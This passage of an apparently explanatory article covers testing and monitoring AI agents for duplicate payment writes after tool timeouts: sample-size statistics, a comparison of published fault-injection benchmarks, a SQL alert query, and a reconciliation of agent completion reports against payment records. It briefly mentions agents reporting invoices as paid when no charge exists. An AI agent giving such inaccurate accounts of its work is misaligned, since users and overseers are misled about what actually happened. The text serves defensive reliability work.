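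The test also needs enough runs for a result of zero duplicates to be meaningful. If the true rate is 1%, a set of about 300 runs still has a 5% chance of containing no duplicates. With 25 runs per setting, as in Mansoor and colleagues' experiment, zero duplicates can't rule out a rate of 10%.

All these figures assume independent runs, but repeats of one task tend to succeed or fail together. If a test has *k* tasks with *m* runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is *ρ*, the runs are worth only about

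***k* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)**

independent ones for estimating a rate. With 12 tasks, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 240 runs are worth about 36. However many repeats the builder adds, the total can never exceed *k*/*ρ*, which is 40 here. More tasks help much more than more repeats.

Testing both versions on the same tasks removes differences in task difficulty, but a check can still help some tasks far more than others. Sah and colleagues' test of the two Llama models had 802 runs per method in which the agent could do the task without a fault. Keys raised recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for this gain if the runs were independent, but they came from only 12 workflows, and the gain was concentrated in a few of them. For example, recovery on wire transfers rose from 65% to 100%, while recovery on renewals of service agreements stayed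 at zero. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the gain ran from 0 to 24 percentage points.

### What existing tests cover

A builder may be able to start from a published test of tool failures, but most of these tests don't cover duplicates. Six of them are relevant here: Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* (2026), Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), Sigdel and Baral's *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), Mazumder and Lia's *AgentCheck* (2026), and *AgentChaos* (2026) by Tan, Sun and colleagues.

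| Test | What it does | Tracks whether a failed write took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's *Did It Happen?* | Gives the same timeout with and without a hidden write | Yes |
| Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* | Counts repeated effects under several retry schemes | Yes |
| Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* | Combines tool faults with reworded tasks and repeated runs | No |
| Sigdel and Baral's *ToolMisuseBench* | Injects replayable faults under limits on steps, calls and retries | No |
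| Mazumder and Lia's *AgentCheck* | Injects replayable faults into agents that use the Model Context Protocol | No |
| Tan and colleagues' *AgentChaos* | Injects faults into the model's responses in systems of several agents | No |

Sun's study is the closest to the paired test described above. According to Li, it uses 81 software-engineering templates and compares plain prompting, advice in the prompt, a status query and a stable key. Five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had the status query or the key. The study leaves out delayed visibility and half-finished writes.

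*IdempotencyBench* keeps a hidden ledger, but its reported results come from scripted agents, so they show the effects of a retry scheme rather than a model's behavior. It found that keys protect only if they stay the same across retries, which LIMBO later confirmed with real models.

Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 simulated tasks over 1,280 runs. Rewording the tasks lowered Gemini's success from 96.9% to 88.1%. Tool faults lowered success by 7.5 percentage points for agents using the plain ReAct pattern and by 10 points for agents that also reflected on failures. The plain agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflecting ones from 35 of 52. That gap could be due to chance. The test also can't show whether either kind of agent would have charged anyone twice, because the fault injector simulates a timeout by returning an error without running the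 tool, so an immediate retry is always safe.

*ToolMisuseBench* has 6,800 tasks and also applies its faults before the tool runs. Sigdel and Baral tested three scripted agents on 1,000 of the tasks, and all three succeeded in 25%. Adding automatic repair of arguments raised the recovery score after timeouts from 0% to 50.2%, but task success after timeouts only rose from 49.9% to 50.2%. Reporting only the recovery score would therefore greatly overstate the benefit to users. Allowing up to 32 tool calls instead of 4 didn't raise task success.

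Li says *AgentCheck* and *AgentChaos* measure task completion but don't check whether a write that appeared to fail actually went through. *AgentChaos* also injects its faults on the model's side, so it is better suited to testing how agents handle garbled or missing model output than how they handle payments.

Sun's pairs, LIMBO, and Sah and colleagues' UndoBench are the better starting points for testing duplicates. *ReliabilityBench* and *ToolMisuseBench* are still useful for testing whether an agent copes with rate limits and changed argument names.

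### Signs in production logs

A sandbox contains only the faults its builder thought of, so the checks need monitoring after launch too. Four signs are worth an automatic alert.

**Repeated writes with new keys.** AWS describes a stable key as the detail that everything else depends on. This query finds invoices for which the scaffold sent several keys in the past week:

```sql
SELECT invoice_id, COUNT(DISTINCT idempotency_key) AS keys
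FROM charge_requests
WHERE sent_at > now() - interval '7 days'
  AND outcome IN ('success', 'unknown')
GROUP BY invoice_id
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT idempotency_key) > 1;
```

It excludes clear failures, because using a new key after one is correct. It also excludes charges without a key, so those need a separate count.

If a check suddenly refuses more calls, the agent may have got worse, or the check may be relying on an outdated customer list or an old version of the tool. Splitting refusals by tool and reason usually narrows down the cause, and a person can label a sample of them to estimate the false-block rate. A drop to zero refusals should also trigger an alert, because a check that crashes and lets every call through refuses nothing.

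The log should store when each approval prompt appeared and when the person answered, because two seconds is hardly enough to read a customer's name, an amount and the record of an earlier attempt. Fast approvals alone don't prove carelessness, since some requests are obviously fine. The builder can occasionally insert a request that should be refused and can't run, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many people catch it.

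A daily script can compare the agent's completion reports with the payment service's list of charges. It should look for invoices that the agent reported as paid but that have no charge, and for invoices with more than one charge. The comparison has to use the service's records, because after a redelivery the agent's transcript and the scaffold's ledger both show a single successful charge. The script should repeat each comparison a few days later to catch requests that arrived late.
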